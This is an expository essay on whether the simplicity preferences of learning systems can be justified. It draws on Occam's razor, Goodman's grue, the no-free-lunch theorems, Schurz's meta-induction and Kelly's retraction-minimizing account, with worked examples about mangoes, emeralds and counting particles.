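# Can the simplicity preferences of learning systems be justified without circularity?

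## What a simplicity preference is, and when its justification is circular

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the evidence equally well. It is named after William of Ockham, a medieval philosopher who warned against positing "plurality" without necessity. The modern principle covers much more than he had in mind, including equations with few terms and explanations with few causes. Scientists appeal to it when they choose between theories, and engineers build versions of it into learning systems, which are programs that work out general rules from examples. People have long disputed whether anything justifies the advice, because a fixed preference for simple theories seems to help them find the truth only if the truth is simple, and they don't know that in advance.

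### Several rules for the same six mangoes

Take a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones before buying, an example that Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use to introduce machine learning. Suppose the shopper scores softness from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy) and has eaten six mangoes so far. The ones at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 were bad, and the ones at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 were good. Many rules fit all six, among them these:

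- The threshold rule: a mango is good if its softness is above 0.45.
- The band rule: a mango is good if its softness lies between 0.45 and 0.9.
- The list rule: a mango is good if its softness is exactly 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

The next mango on the stall has a softness of 0.95. The threshold rule classifies it as good, while the band rule and the list rule classify it as bad. The six records can't show which answer is right, because all three rules classify those mangoes the same way. Most people would reject the list rule at once. The threshold rule is simpler than the band rule, but anyone who has bitten into an overripe mango will choose the band rule, because they know something about fruit that isn't in the six records.

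Each of these rules is a hypothesis, a rule that a learner may output. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses it may choose from, such as all thresholds. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. The bias can be a restriction, as when the learner considers only thresholds, or a preference, as when it considers bands too but takes a threshold whenever one fits. A family of counting theorems that restate David Hume's problem of induction shows that every learner that makes predictions has such a bias. Even the list rule comes from a bias, the expectation that unfamiliar mangoes are bad.

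Developers who train an AI system on examples of good conduct are in the shopper's position. The examples fit the values the developers intend, but they also fit proxies, which are other standards that agree with those values on all or most of the training cases. Which standard the system follows in a new situation depends on its inductive bias, so it matters whether anyone can show that a bias towards simplicity leads to the intended one.

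Some vocabulary makes "leads to the right one" precise. The empirical error of a hypothesis $h$ is the share of the training sample $S$ on which it is wrong:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in S : h(x) \neq y\}|}{|S|}.$$

All three mango rules have an empirical error of 0. The shopper cares about something else, the true risk, which is the probability of a mistake on a new mango:

$$L_D(h) = P_{(X,Y) \sim D}\,[h(X) \neq Y].$$

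Here $D$ is the unknown distribution that determines both which mangoes turn up and which of them are good. The definition assumes that past and future cases come independently from one fixed distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, sets out the standard theory on this basis. In a sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026) concedes that the assumption already works as a kind of "uniformity of nature" principle, and that statisticians disagree about how often it is realistic. The assumption fails if the shopper learns at a street market in June and then buys from a supermarket in December, where the fruit has spent weeks in cold storage. Such a difference between training cases and later ones is called a distribution shift.

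A learner overfits when its hypothesis does well on the sample and much worse on new cases. Suppose half of all mangoes on sale are good and softness varies continuously. Then the list rule, after a perfect score on the first six, labels practically every new mango bad and is wrong half the time. Its generalization gap, the difference between true risk and empirical error, is one half. A learner underfits when nothing in its hypothesis class fits well. A shopper who chooses only between "all mangoes are good" and "all mangoes are bad" gets three of the six wrong either way, and half of all future ones. The generalization gap is then zero, so a small gap doesn't by itself show that a learner can tell good mangoes from bad ones.

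### What counts as simple

Preferring simpler theories requires a measure of simplicity, and there are several that can disagree. Philosophers commonly distinguish parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of things a theory postulates, from elegance, which concerns how few and how concise its principles are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* describes a case where the two conflict. Astronomers who postulated Neptune added a planet but kept the laws of celestial mechanics free of complications. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a less clear-cut case. Some psychologists explain each experiment on chimpanzees by a separate habit of reading behaviour, while others explain all the experiments by one capacity for reading minds, and both camps can call their own account simpler.

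In statistics the usual measure of simplicity is the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line $y = a + bx$ has two and a parabola has three; the threshold rule has one and the band rule has two. This measure works well enough for polynomials but fails for some other families. Sterkenburg repeats a standard example, the family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, whose only parameter is $\alpha$. There are arbitrarily large sets of points that this family can divide into positives and negatives in every possible way, so it counts as simple despite being very flexible. Parameter counts also change when someone rewrites the same family with more or fewer symbols.

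Smoothness, meaning how gently a curve bends, has a similar weakness. A straight line plotted against softness becomes a curve when plotted against the logarithm of softness, even though the fruit is the same.

Description length is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis in a chosen language. If the language is a programming language, the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It is the most general of these measures because it applies to anything a computer can represent.

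Capacity, unlike all of these, is a property of a hypothesis class. It is roughly how many different labelings the class can fit, and learning theorists usually measure it by the VC dimension. A class of three hypotheses has a small capacity even if each of the three is a very complicated polynomial. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that much confusion comes from using the word "simplicity" for both classes and single hypotheses. Theorems connect the simplicity of a class to good generalization, and people then cite those theorems to support a preference among single hypotheses, to which the theorems don't apply. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls the word "simplicity" vague and its relevance to science in general obscure. That seems too strong for capacity, which has an exact definition, but fair for much of the rest.

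### Grue, and why description length needs a language

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the example that poses the most serious problem for description length. Pick some future time $t$. Following the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before $t$, or blue and not examined before $t$. A thing is bleen if it is blue and examined before $t$, or green and not examined before $t$. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but an emerald first examined after $t$ would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

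Whether a predicate's definition includes a date depends on which words a language treats as basic. "Grue" seems contrived in English because we need a date to define it. But a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green", as "examined before $t$ and grue, or not so examined and bleen". The definitions are symmetrical, so nothing in the grammar or logic of the two languages marks one of them as the natural one.

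The emerald example also applies to a learner that prefers short programs, and Kelly's *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005) makes the point with codes. Suppose the instruments report green as 0 and blue as 1, and $t$ falls just after the thousandth emerald, so the learner has seen a thousand zeros. If all emeralds are green, the zeros continue forever, and a very short program can print them. If all emeralds are grue, the string switches to ones after a thousand zeros, and its program is about ten bits longer because it has to contain the number 1,000. The learner therefore predicts that the next emerald will be green. If the instruments instead report grue as 1 and bleen as 0, the same thousand emeralds produce a thousand ones. "All grue" is now the string of endless ones, and "all green" is the string that switches after a thousand places. The learner still prefers short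 programs, but it now predicts that the next emerald will be blue.

A partial answer is that any general-purpose programming language can run a translator for any other, so the shortest descriptions of a given string in two such languages differ by at most a constant, the length of the translator. The choice of language therefore stops mattering for hypotheses whose lengths differ enormously. Kelly finds little comfort in this, because the constant can be arbitrarily large, and someone who wants to reverse any number of rankings can look for a language that does it. In the emerald case the lengths differ by only about ten bits, and a translator between the two codes also has to contain the number 1,000, so the constant is large enough to cover the whole difference.

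This dependence on language goes beyond odd colour words. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that every prior amounts to a simplicity preference in some language. A prior is the set of weights a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing data. Given a prior $\nu$, one can always build a code that names each hypothesis $x$ in about $\log_2 (1/\nu(x))$ bits. A shopper who gives the list rule a weight of one half can give it a one-bit name, and no hypothesis has a shorter name in that shopper's code. "Prefer the hypothesis with the shortest description" therefore rules out nothing until someone fixes the language.

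Goodman's own solution appealed to past use. People have often projected "green" from past cases to future ones, and have hardly ever projected "grue", so "green" is better entrenched and should be preferred. This describes how people choose their predicates, but it gives no reason to expect entrenched predicates to succeed. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, tries to use the symmetry of the definitions against Goodman, arguing that it removes whatever the riddle added to the older problem that past patterns can continue in many ways. Even if Norton is right, the language in which a learner measures description length still has to come from somewhere.

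### Circular arguments, and three ways to read the advice

An argument for a simplicity preference is circular when it assumes that the truth is simple, or probably is. An example is "Nature likes simple rules, the threshold rule is simpler than the band rule, so the threshold rule is probably right." Kelly objects that the same reasoning could "explain" any bias and therefore doesn't really explain any of them, though Kelly accepts that circular reasoning need not be irrational and that knowledge may have no foundation beyond all doubt. The argument would work just as well with "complicated" in place of "simple" throughout.

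An argument can rest on an assumption without being circular. The i.i.d. assumption is a strong claim about the world, but it has nothing to do with simplicity. It can hold whether a mango's quality depends on a simple threshold or on a rule that takes a whole book to state.

Whether an argument for the razor needs to assume a simple world depends on what people mean by the razor. Some mean only that simple rules are convenient. The threshold rule, for example, fits on a card and takes a second to apply. Nobody disputes this, but it is no reason to think the rule is right about the mango at 0.95.

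Others mean that the world itself is simple. Isaac Newton wrote that "Nature is pleased with simplicity", and in an unpublished manuscript he based his principles of parsimony on the claim that God made the laws of nature. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys stated the idea mathematically, postulating that simpler equations have higher prior probabilities. On this reading the assumption is explicit, and its defenders have to support it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook page *Occam's Razor* (2016), thinks that experience flatly contradicts it. He may be dismissing it too quickly, since so much depends on how simplicity is measured, but his objection shows that the assumption is far from obvious.

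The remaining possibility is that preferring simple hypotheses is a good method even if the world is not simple. A means-ends justification would argue for this by naming a goal, stating some assumptions, and proving that a learner needs the preference to reach the goal, or does best with it. Sterkenburg wants such a justification, one that relies on neither a taste for simplicity nor an assumption that the truth is simple. Kelly wants one too, but for a different goal. The philosopher Elliott Sober doubts that any single argument will suffice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that parsimony is reasonable in a given field only because of background facts about that field, and that the general question of why simplicity should count may have no non-circular answer.

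### Kelly's verdict on the textbook defences

Kelly starts by observing that an indicator has to be sensitive to what it indicates. Occam's razor gives the answer "simple" however complex the truth is, so using it to learn about the world would be like reading the temperature from a thermometer with no mercury. He then reviews the usual defences and finds each of them wishful, circular or irrelevant.

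His example of wishful thinking is the argument that simple theories are easier to test and explain more. They may have these virtues, but if the truth is complicated, the true theory lacks them, and wanting it to have them is not evidence that it does.

The circular defences are Bayesian. In the crude version, simple theories come out ahead because they were given high prior probabilities. A subtler version builds the same preference into priors that look fair. Suppose a simple theory can be true in only one way, and a complex rival in ten mutually exclusive ways. Each theory gets a prior probability of one half, and the rival's half is split evenly, so each of its versions gets one twentieth. Data then rule out nine of those versions and fit the tenth exactly as well as they fit the simple theory. The simple theory is now ten times as probable as its rival, but only because it started ten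 times as probable as the surviving version. If all eleven possibilities had started with equal probability, the two survivors would have ended up equally probable. A prior that is even between the theories is therefore uneven between their versions, and vice versa.

Kelly's example of an irrelevant defence of simplicity is the overfitting argument, the best-known one in statistics. Extra parameters let a model fit the noise in the sample, so a simpler model often predicts better. Kelly accepts this but denies that it has anything to do with finding the true theory. Even if a statistician knew the true theory, and it had many parameters, fitting them to a small sample could give worse predictions than an oversimplified theory would.

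That last verdict holds only for people who share Kelly's goal. The mango shopper cares about being wrong less often, which the argument from overfitting directly addresses, and not about finding the true theory of ripening. Kelly answers that a true theory also supports conclusions about the effects of interventions, while a model that merely predicts well may not. This difference matters if the shopper puts the mangoes in the fridge, because refrigeration is an intervention.

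Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, broadly shares the low opinion of the standard defences. Anyone offering a better one has to answer four questions. First, does the method find the true theory, or does it make few mistakes on new cases? Second, under which assumptions does it do so, and is one of them, perhaps in disguise, that the truth is simple? Third, how much data does it need? A guarantee of eventual success is compatible with any behaviour over the first million mangoes. Fourth, which choice does the argument leave unjustified? Somebody has to pick the language, the prior or the hypothesis class, and in the emerald case one such choice, made when someone wired up the instruments, determined the whole prediction.

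## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The no-free-lunch theorems show that data alone can't settle what a learner should predict, so someone has to choose a language, a prior or a hypothesis class. The computer scientist David Wolpert published the best known of these theorems in the 1990s. Their name refers to the saying that nobody gets a free lunch, because a learner that does well in some situations does worse in others as a result. The simplest version can be proved with a little counting, but people have drawn very different lessons from the theorems, including that no learning algorithm is better than its exact opposite.

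### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version with finitely many inputs and outputs. An unknown function $f^*$ assigns one of $k$ possible outputs to each of $n$ possible inputs, and the learner has seen the correct outputs for $m$ of the inputs. Exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions agree with what it has seen. For any unseen input $x'$ and any possible output $y'$, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those functions assign $y'$ to $x'$.

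A function that agrees with the observations is fixed at the $m$ observed inputs but can independently take any of $k$ values at each of the other $n-m$ inputs, so there are $k^{n-m}$ such functions. If we also fix the function's value at one of those other inputs, $x'$, then $n-m-1$ inputs remain free. That leaves $k^{n-m-1}$ functions, whichever value we fix at $x'$.

So whatever the learner predicts at $x'$, its prediction is correct for only one in $k$ of the functions that fit the data. A more sophisticated learner does no better, because all these functions produce the same training data.

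The usual statistical methods don't help either. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on all functions still has equal weights on the ones that fit the data, and so gives every answer at $x'$ a probability of $1/k$, however many other inputs the data cover. A function drawn at random from those that fit the data will almost certainly fail a test on a large set of fresh inputs. If we keep drawing until one passes, its values outside the training and test sets are still random guesses.

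### Nineteen inputs and three observations

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. By the counting theorem, $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit these three observations, and for each of the 19 possible answers, $19^{15}$ of them (about 15 quintillion) give that answer.

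Almost everyone will guess that 0 goes to 0, because the function $f_1(x) = x$ fits. But so does this cubic, in arithmetic that wraps round at 19 like a clock with 19 hours:

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11).$$

The added product is zero only at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ agrees with $f_1$ there and disagrees at the other 16 inputs. It sends 0 to 9. Multiplying out on the same clock gives $f_2(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$.

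A natural way to defend $f_1$ is to compare the sizes of hypothesis classes. There are $19^4 = 130{,}321$ polynomials of degree three or less, enough to overfit three observations, and 19 of them fit, one for each possible answer at 0. There are only $19^2 = 361$ straight lines $a_1x + a_0$, and one of them fits. A good fit from such a small class looks like better evidence.

But $f_2$ also belongs to a small class, the functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. This class also has 361 members, and only $f_2$ fits the observations. Two observations are enough to single out a function in either class, so the third is a test, which both functions pass.

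Ebtekar and colleagues admit that this class of cubics may feel like cheating, since they took its first two terms from $f_2$, which they had built to fit the data. But they ask what, other than our existing preference for $f_1$, makes this class look tailored when the class of lines does not. If $f_1$ is the truth and the learner sees some other three inputs, the special cubics can fit the data only if the inputs add up to 4 (wrapping round at 19), which is true of one triple in 19. If $f_2$ is the truth, a straight line can fit under the same condition. Choosing a class after seeing the data is suspicious, but someone who had written down the special cubics in advance would have the same record so far as someone who had written down the lines.

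Low degree isn't a reliable sign of the truth in any case. A function that outputs 0 for inputs 0 through 9 and 10 for inputs 10 through 18 is a threshold rule like the one for mangoes, and most people would call it simple. Yet the straight line that fits it best is the constant 0, which is wrong on nine of the 19 inputs.

A small hypothesis class therefore protects the learner from overfitting, but it protects against underfitting only if it contains something close to the truth, and nobody can tell from its size whether it does.

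### Average case and worst case

Wolpert's theorems are about the average performance of whole learning algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of someone who guesses every morning whether today's oatmeal will be tasty, going only by the previous mornings. Over three mornings, there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Each rule makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. This is because, for a given rule, each pattern of hits and misses corresponds to exactly one history.

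The same holds for classification. If there are two labels and every possible labeling of the inputs gets equal weight, every algorithm has an expected error of one half on inputs outside its training set. Wolpert leaves out the training inputs, which the true risk includes, because an algorithm may get those right just by memorizing them. He concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average", and he meant this to include cross-validation, the standard practice of trying several algorithms on part of the data and keeping the one that does best on the rest. Averaged equally over all labelings, cross-validation does no better than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one that does worst.

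The no-free-lunch theorems depend on giving equal weight to all labelings. This amounts to assuming that the labels are coin flips, so the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest, and all learners do equally badly. George Boole saw the same problem in 1854: if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the others, we can learn nothing about the next draw from the previous ones.

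Wolpert (2021) replies in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that the theorems assume nothing about the real world and that the uniform average is a mathematical tool. He adds that one can also average over all priors, and that, loosely speaking, as many priors favour algorithm A over algorithm B as favour B over A. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are rightly unconvinced, because the question of what justifies equal weights now arises for the priors.

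Sterkenburg and Grünwald also discuss a theorem from a standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David that, unlike Wolpert's, does not assume equal weights. It assumes that the data are i.i.d. and that the sample covers at most half of the possible inputs. Then for every learner there is some distribution on which its expected true risk is at least one quarter, even though another learner has zero risk on that distribution.

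The proof uses an average only as an intermediate step. Let all inputs be equally likely. At least half of them are missing from the sample, and averaged over all labelings, the learner gets half of the missing ones wrong. Its average risk is therefore at least a quarter, so its risk must be at least that high on some labeling. A learner that always outputs that labeling makes no mistakes on it. Accepting this proof does not require believing that all labelings are equally likely.

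The conclusion is weaker, however. Every learner fails somewhere, but the theorem doesn't establish how often anyone will run into such a case, or that all learners are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point to results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences. In that setting, every learner has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and in some others, so no learner is best. The whole family of theorems seems to show that no fixed procedure for turning data into predictions does well in every situation where some procedure would.

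### Why a good track record can't be the foundation

A corollary by Ebtekar and colleagues addresses the usual defence of preferring straight lines to odd cubics, which is that such preferences have worked well in the past. Suppose a researcher has met a hundred problems with 19 inputs and 19 outputs, has learned the complete function each time, and has found a straight line every time. Problem 101 could be any of $19^{19}$ functions, about two septillion. If these functions are numbered, the series of problems is itself a function from each problem's number to the number of its function, so the counting theorem applies again. Among all the ways the series could continue, each function occurs equally often as problem 101, so only 361 in every $19^{19}$ continuations give a straight line.

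The no-free-lunch result also holds when evolution does the learning. In a toy model from the same paper, each creature in an infinite population is born with some function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures that answer $x$ with $x$ survive. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has the right answers to those three. If the first generation was an even mix of all functions, only one in 19 of these survivors lives through a fourth day with a new input, which is no better than chance. Selection here works exactly like Bayesian updating, with the first generation as the prior. If simple functions were more common at the start, more creatures would survive the fourth day. Ebtekar and colleagues consider this starting mix plausible for real life, because molecules can form simple computing machines more easily than complicated ones.

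Research and evolution can still produce excellent biases, but an argument from their past success already relies on a bias, the expectation that later problems will resemble earlier ones. Hume made this point about circularity. Wesley Salmon illustrated it in 1957 with someone who expects every pattern to reverse. That person can argue in the same way that reversal has always failed so far, so it is bound to succeed next time. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore want a starting bias that needs no track record, and they propose a bias towards short programs with access to all the information already at hand.

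### Justification relative to a hypothesis class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that every fixed procedure from data to predictions has a bias, but they deny that all algorithms are therefore equally unjustified. They point out that many standard algorithms take as input both the data and a model, which is a hypothesis class or prior that the user has to supply. Such an algorithm isn't tied to any particular bias, so it makes little sense to judge it by whether the world suits it, rather than by how well it uses whatever model it is given.

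Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which picks the hypothesis in a class $H$ with the fewest mistakes on the sample. If $H$ is finite and the $m$ training cases are i.i.d., its choice $\hat h$ satisfies

$$E[L_D(\hat h)] \;\le\; \min_{h \in H} L_D(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H|}{2m}}$$

for every distribution $D$. With the 361 straight lines and 1,000 training cases, the last term is about 0.05. The learner's expected risk is then at most five percentage points above that of the best line, whatever the truth is. With three training cases the term is 0.99, so the guarantee is practically empty.

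This guarantee is model-relative, since it compares the learner only with the best hypothesis in a class that the user chose. It is still enough to distinguish the method from its opposite, because the same mathematics shows that an algorithm that picks the hypothesis with the most mistakes on the training data ends up close to the worst in the class. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the algorithms it chooses among, and anti-cross-validation tends toward the worst of them.

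This guarantee is compatible with all algorithms being equal on Wolpert's average. When labels are coin flips and there are very many inputs, practically every hypothesis in a small class is wrong about half the time, so the best and the worst have nearly the same error rate and it hardly matters which one a method finds. The guarantee is also compatible with the worst-case theorem, because a rival can beat empirical risk minimization by a wide margin only by using a different class.

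This reply rebuts the sceptic's most striking claim, that a sensible method and its reverse are equally good, but it doesn't justify choosing one class over another. The bound depends on $H$ only through its size and its best member. The lines and the special cubics both have 361 members, so the guaranteed margin over the best member is the same for both. The bound gives no reason to expect the best line to be better than the best special cubic, so it doesn't justify a preference for $f_1$ over $f_2$.

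Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede the general point. They side with philosophers who think Hume was wrong to look for one assumption behind all induction, because each inference has its own local one. Elliott Sober called Hume's mistake a logical error, like concluding from "everyone has a mother" that someone is everyone's mother. But local assumptions need support too, and that support will rest on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own, so the circle becomes a regress. Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than a single enormous assumption about the universe, and it is certainly closer to how scientists argue. Even so, Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the question of ultimate justification comes back to the original problem of induction.

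The guarantee also needs the i.i.d. assumption, or something not much weaker, which is itself a bias in favour of the future resembling the past. And the reply works best when someone actually chooses a class because of what they know about the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the method is much harder to separate from the model in deep neural networks, so it is unclear whose choice the justification would be relative to.

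### Schurz's meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks induction can be justified without assuming anything about the world. His book *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019) builds on Hans Reichenbach's argument that if any method of prediction works, induction does, so we lose nothing by using it. But there could be sequences that a clairvoyant predicts perfectly and ordinary induction doesn't. Schurz therefore applies induction to methods rather than to events, so that someone using it would start to follow the clairvoyant's predictions if they kept being right.

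Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, reconstructs the argument as a game. In each round, $K$ methods predict the next event with a number between 0 and 1, and so does the meta-inductivist, who can see the other predictions and everyone's past record. A loss function, such as the distance between prediction and outcome, then scores them all. The meta-inductivist's regret relative to a method is how much more loss the meta-inductivist has suffered than that method so far. In one version of the strategy, the meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of all the predictions, with weights proportional to these regrets, and ignores methods that have done no better than the average itself. After $T$ rounds,

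$$\text{loss}_T(\text{meta-inductivist}) \;\le\; \min_{P}\, \text{loss}_T(P) + \sqrt{\frac{K}{T}},$$

where $\text{loss}_T$ is the average loss per round and $P$ ranges over the $K$ methods. With ten methods the gap is at most 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100,000. Exponential weights improve the dependence on the number of methods, giving a gap of the order of $\sqrt{\ln K / T}$.

This holds for every sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the strategy. It does not require the events to be i.i.d.

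The guarantee depends on averaging the methods' predictions. Suppose predictions must be yes or no, and the pool contains one method that always predicts yes and one that always predicts no. An opponent can make the meta-inductivist wrong in every round, while one of the two methods must be right at least half the time. A meta-inductivist that may answer "one half" loses exactly half a point in each round where it does so, and can keep up with the better method. Letting the meta-inductivist toss coins restores the guarantee for yes-or-no predictions, but only for expected losses and only if the events do not depend on the tosses. The proof also requires a finite pool.

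This alone favours no particular method. To justify ordinary induction, Schurz adds the observation that scientific methods have so far predicted better than horoscopes and the like, so the meta-inductivist now gives them the most weight. Sterkenburg thinks the argument achieves a good deal, but notes that it needs a very strong empirical claim about the past success of science. He also thinks it can at best justify following science for now, since the weights will shift if another method builds a better record.

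Wolpert accepts the mathematics but disputes what it achieves. If we average over all sequences, the meta-inductivist is wrong half the time in the yes-or-no setting, like every other method. This is consistent with the regret bound, which compares two methods on the same sequence, whereas his theorems average each method's performance separately. One method could do slightly better than another on most sequences and much worse on a few, yet have the same average. Wolpert calls such differences head-to-head distinctions and agrees that they allow free lunches. But he argues that conventional Bayesian decision theory evaluates each method only by its own expected loss, so a head-to-head advantage is no reason to prefer a method. He also thinks the bound has little to do with real science, where researchers compare a handful of theories and don't revise them after every observation.

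He supports this with an example that uses two algorithms. For every new input, one predicts the most common label in the training data and the other predicts the rarest. Cross-validation picks one of them and anti-cross-validation picks the other, so their error rates always add up to 1. If all inputs have the same label, anti-cross-validation is wrong every time. By the no-free-lunch theorem, some other prior must offset this by making anti-cross-validation err less than half the time, and therefore cross-validation more than half the time. So a method like cross-validation does not always succeed when some other method does.

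That refutes Reichenbach's slogan but not the regret bound, which covers only methods in the pool. If anti-cross-validation had been in the pool, the meta-inductivist would have learned to follow it. Wolpert's appeal to decision theory is also less decisive than it sounds, because computing an expected loss requires a prior, and the original problem was the lack of a justified one. Someone without a justified prior can reasonably value a guarantee of never falling far behind the best available method.

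The surviving guarantee is model-relative, with a pool of methods in place of a hypothesis class. It needs fewer assumptions than the guarantee for empirical risk minimization, but it has the same gap. For example, a pool might contain two methods for predicting the colour of emeralds, one that always predicts green and one that predicts green up to today and blue from tomorrow on, as a believer in grue would. Their records are identical, so a meta-inductivist who weights methods by past losses alone gives them equal weight and assigns green tomorrow a probability of one half. A confident forecast of green requires excluding the grue method or giving it less weight from the start. Schurz excludes it by assuming that the events are described in "qualitative" predicates, a notion he takes from Rudolf Carnap. Sterkenburg calls this a weak response, since Goodman had rejected Carnap's proposal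 from the beginning.

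## Reaching the truth with the fewest changes of mind

Kelly thinks that the green and grue methods, despite their identical records, differ in how often each might have to take back an answer before reaching the true one. He builds on formal learning theory, a mathematical study of inquiry that Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold started in the 1960s. He aims to show, without treating simplicity as a sign of truth, that people who prefer simple theories reach the truth more directly, even when the truth is complicated.

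### Settling a question in the long run

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* introduces the framework with an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. A possible world is an endless sequence of raven observations. The question groups these worlds by which answer is true in them, "all black" or "not all black". A method is a rule that assigns every finite sequence of observations an answer, or "?" for no opinion. It solves the problem if, in every possible world, it eventually settles on the true answer and never changes it.

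A bold ornithologist says "all black" until a raven of another colour turns up, and "not all black" from then on. This method solves the problem. A sceptic who says only what the observations prove does not solve it, because the sceptic never answers if every raven is black. Learning theorists grant that the next raven could be white, however many black ones have been seen. They object only that the sceptic fails to answer the question. In William James's phrase, "no bell tolls" when inquiry reaches the truth, so the bold ornithologist may never know that the current answer is final.

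Some questions require a method that can change its answer before the data contradict it. Suppose that either all but finitely many ravens are black or all but finitely many are white. No finite run of observations refutes either answer, so someone who keeps a hypothesis until the data contradict it may keep a false one forever. A method that changes its answer whenever more than 70% of the observed ravens have the other colour eventually settles on the true answer.

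But convergence of this kind doesn't require a preference for simplicity. Lu (2026), in *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, works out exactly when a learner who predicts labels one at a time can be sure of making only finitely many mistakes. If the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner can be sure of this exactly when the hypotheses can be numbered too. The learner always follows the first hypothesis on the numbered list that fits all the data. If the true hypothesis is tenth, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake rules out a hypothesis listed before the true one.

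The guarantee holds for any order of the list, even one with a million contrived rules ahead of the true one. Wesley Salmon criticized this weakness much earlier, and Lu notes that the theorem doesn't determine what counts as simple or guarantee the fewest revisions. Kelly argues that a bias doesn't help people reach the truth just because they can reach it despite the bias, any more than a flat tyre helps people get to work because they can fix it.

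### Counting particles

Kelly therefore considers both whether a method eventually reaches the truth and how many changes of mind it takes to get there. In his example, an experiment emits particles at irregular intervals, and physicists have to say how many it will emit in total. They know that the number is finite, but not when the last particle will come.

A cautious physicist always answers with the number of particles seen so far, while a hasty one answers "one" before any has appeared. Suppose that nothing appears for a long time. The hasty physicist can keep this answer for years but must eventually retract it and say "none", because there may be no particles, and keeping it forever would then mean never reaching the true answer. If a particle then appears, the hasty physicist has to change back to "one". That makes two retractions, while the cautious physicist has made only one, from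 "none" to "one".

Here is how many retractions each physicist makes in the three kinds of world with at most one particle:

| What happens | Cautious | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
| No particle ever appears | 0 | 1 |
| A particle appears after the hasty physicist has switched to "none" | 1 | 2 |
| A particle appears while the hasty physicist is still saying "one" | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that haste can help. Kelly doesn't deny this, but he compares worst cases among worlds with the same number of particles. With no particles, the hasty physicist makes one retraction and the cautious one makes none. With one particle, the hasty physicist makes two in the worst case and the cautious one makes one.

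Kelly explains the idea with a lost motorist who asks a local resident for directions. The resident sends everyone to the same motorway entrance without knowing where they are going. This is good advice even for someone whose house lies in the other direction, because the back roads end in the mountains, and a motorist who takes them will have to turn round and drive past the resident again. Fixed advice can therefore help people reach a destination the adviser doesn't know. The advice to start with the simplest theory is supposed to help in the same way.

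Particles stand for anything that may take arbitrarily long to show up but stays on the record once it has. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, calls such things empirical effects and uses curve fitting as an example. Suppose a law has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i \in S} a_i x^i,$$

where $S$ is the finite set of powers that really occur in it, each with a coefficient $a_i$ other than zero. Measurements of $f(x)$ give intervals that narrow over time but never shrink to a point. If the law is a constant, a very slightly tilted line will always fit the intervals as well. If the law is that tilted line, sufficiently precise measurements will eventually rule out every constant, and this is the first effect. A very slight curve still fits at that stage, so there may be a second. Finding the true form of the law comes down to finding all the effects that will ever appear.

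### Simplicity as what is still to come

Let $S_e$ be the set of effects in the data $e$ collected so far, and $S_w$ the set of all effects that will ever appear in world $w$. Kelly defines the complexity of $w$, given the data, as the number of effects still to come:

$$c(w,e) = |S_w| - |S_e|.$$

In Kelly's sense, the simplest answer is that no more effects will appear, even if another answer has a shorter description. After 999,999 particles have appeared, the simplest answer is that there are 999,999, although "a million" is quicker to say.

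Kelly also gives a more general definition of complexity, because real data don't come sorted into effects. It supposes an opponent who controls the data and wants to make a physicist change answers as often as possible. A sequence of answers is forcible if the opponent can make every method that solves the problem give those answers in that order, perhaps with others in between. In the particle problem, "none, one, two" is forcible, but "two, one, none" is not, because the opponent can't take back a particle that has already appeared. Theories that come later in forcible sequences are more complex. The definition depends only on which worlds are possible and which answer is true in each, so recoding green and blue as grue and bleen doesn't change it.

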